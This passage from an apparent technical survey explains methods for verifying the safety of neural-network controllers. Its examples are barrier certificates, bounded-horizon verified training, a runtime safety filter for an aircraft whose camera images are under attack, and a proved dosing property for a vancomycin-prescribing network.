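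Checking a certificate involves only one step of the loop, so approximation errors don't accumulate over time. But the last condition has to hold in every state where B ≤ 0, and this region may be much larger than the sets that a forward search visits. Akinwande and colleagues note that finding B is often hard in practice, and Wu and colleagues say that proofs based on invariant sets have been extremely difficult beyond the simplest dynamics. Engineers can train a second neural network to serve as B, but then they have to verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Reachability without a horizon is undecidable, so no procedure can settle it for every loop.

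Wu and colleagues instead train controllers so that their safety can be proved over long bounded horizons. Training starts with safety for one step and extends the horizon one step at a time. The algorithm also stores regions that come close to the unsafe set, so that training for later steps doesn't undo safety at earlier ones. Across five driving and drone tasks, the verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. A bounded proof can be enough for a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a group of obstacles.

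An invariant set can also protect a machine while it is running. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) consider an attacker who alters the camera images of a taxiing aircraft. They use Hamilton-Jacobi analysis to compute a safe set of states from which some command can always keep the aircraft on the runway. At each step, a network verifier bounds the positions and headings that are consistent with the altered image. If the planned command would keep the aircraft in the safe set from all of these states, a safety filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case outcome.

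In simulation, an attacked aircraft left the runway without the filter and stayed on it with the filter. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds for each 0.1-second time step. Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the aircraft safe at every later step under several assumptions. One is that the state-estimating network's error has a known limit when nobody has altered the image, so the proof again depends on how well engineers know what the camera can produce.

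An unbounded proof also depends on the choice of unsafe set. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. High concentrations can damage the kidneys, and low ones may fail to cure the infection. If c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose and C is the safe limit, the network must satisfy

c + K·f(c) ≤ C for every c ≤ C

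where K is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose for the patient. Each new dose therefore keeps the concentration within the limit, so the patient is still within it when the next dose is due. Sirman and colleagues used a theorem prover to extend this argument to any number of doses, based on a simplified model of the body.

The unsafe set contains only drug concentrations above the limit, so a network that always prescribed a dose of zero would satisfy the same property and leave the patient's infection untreated.
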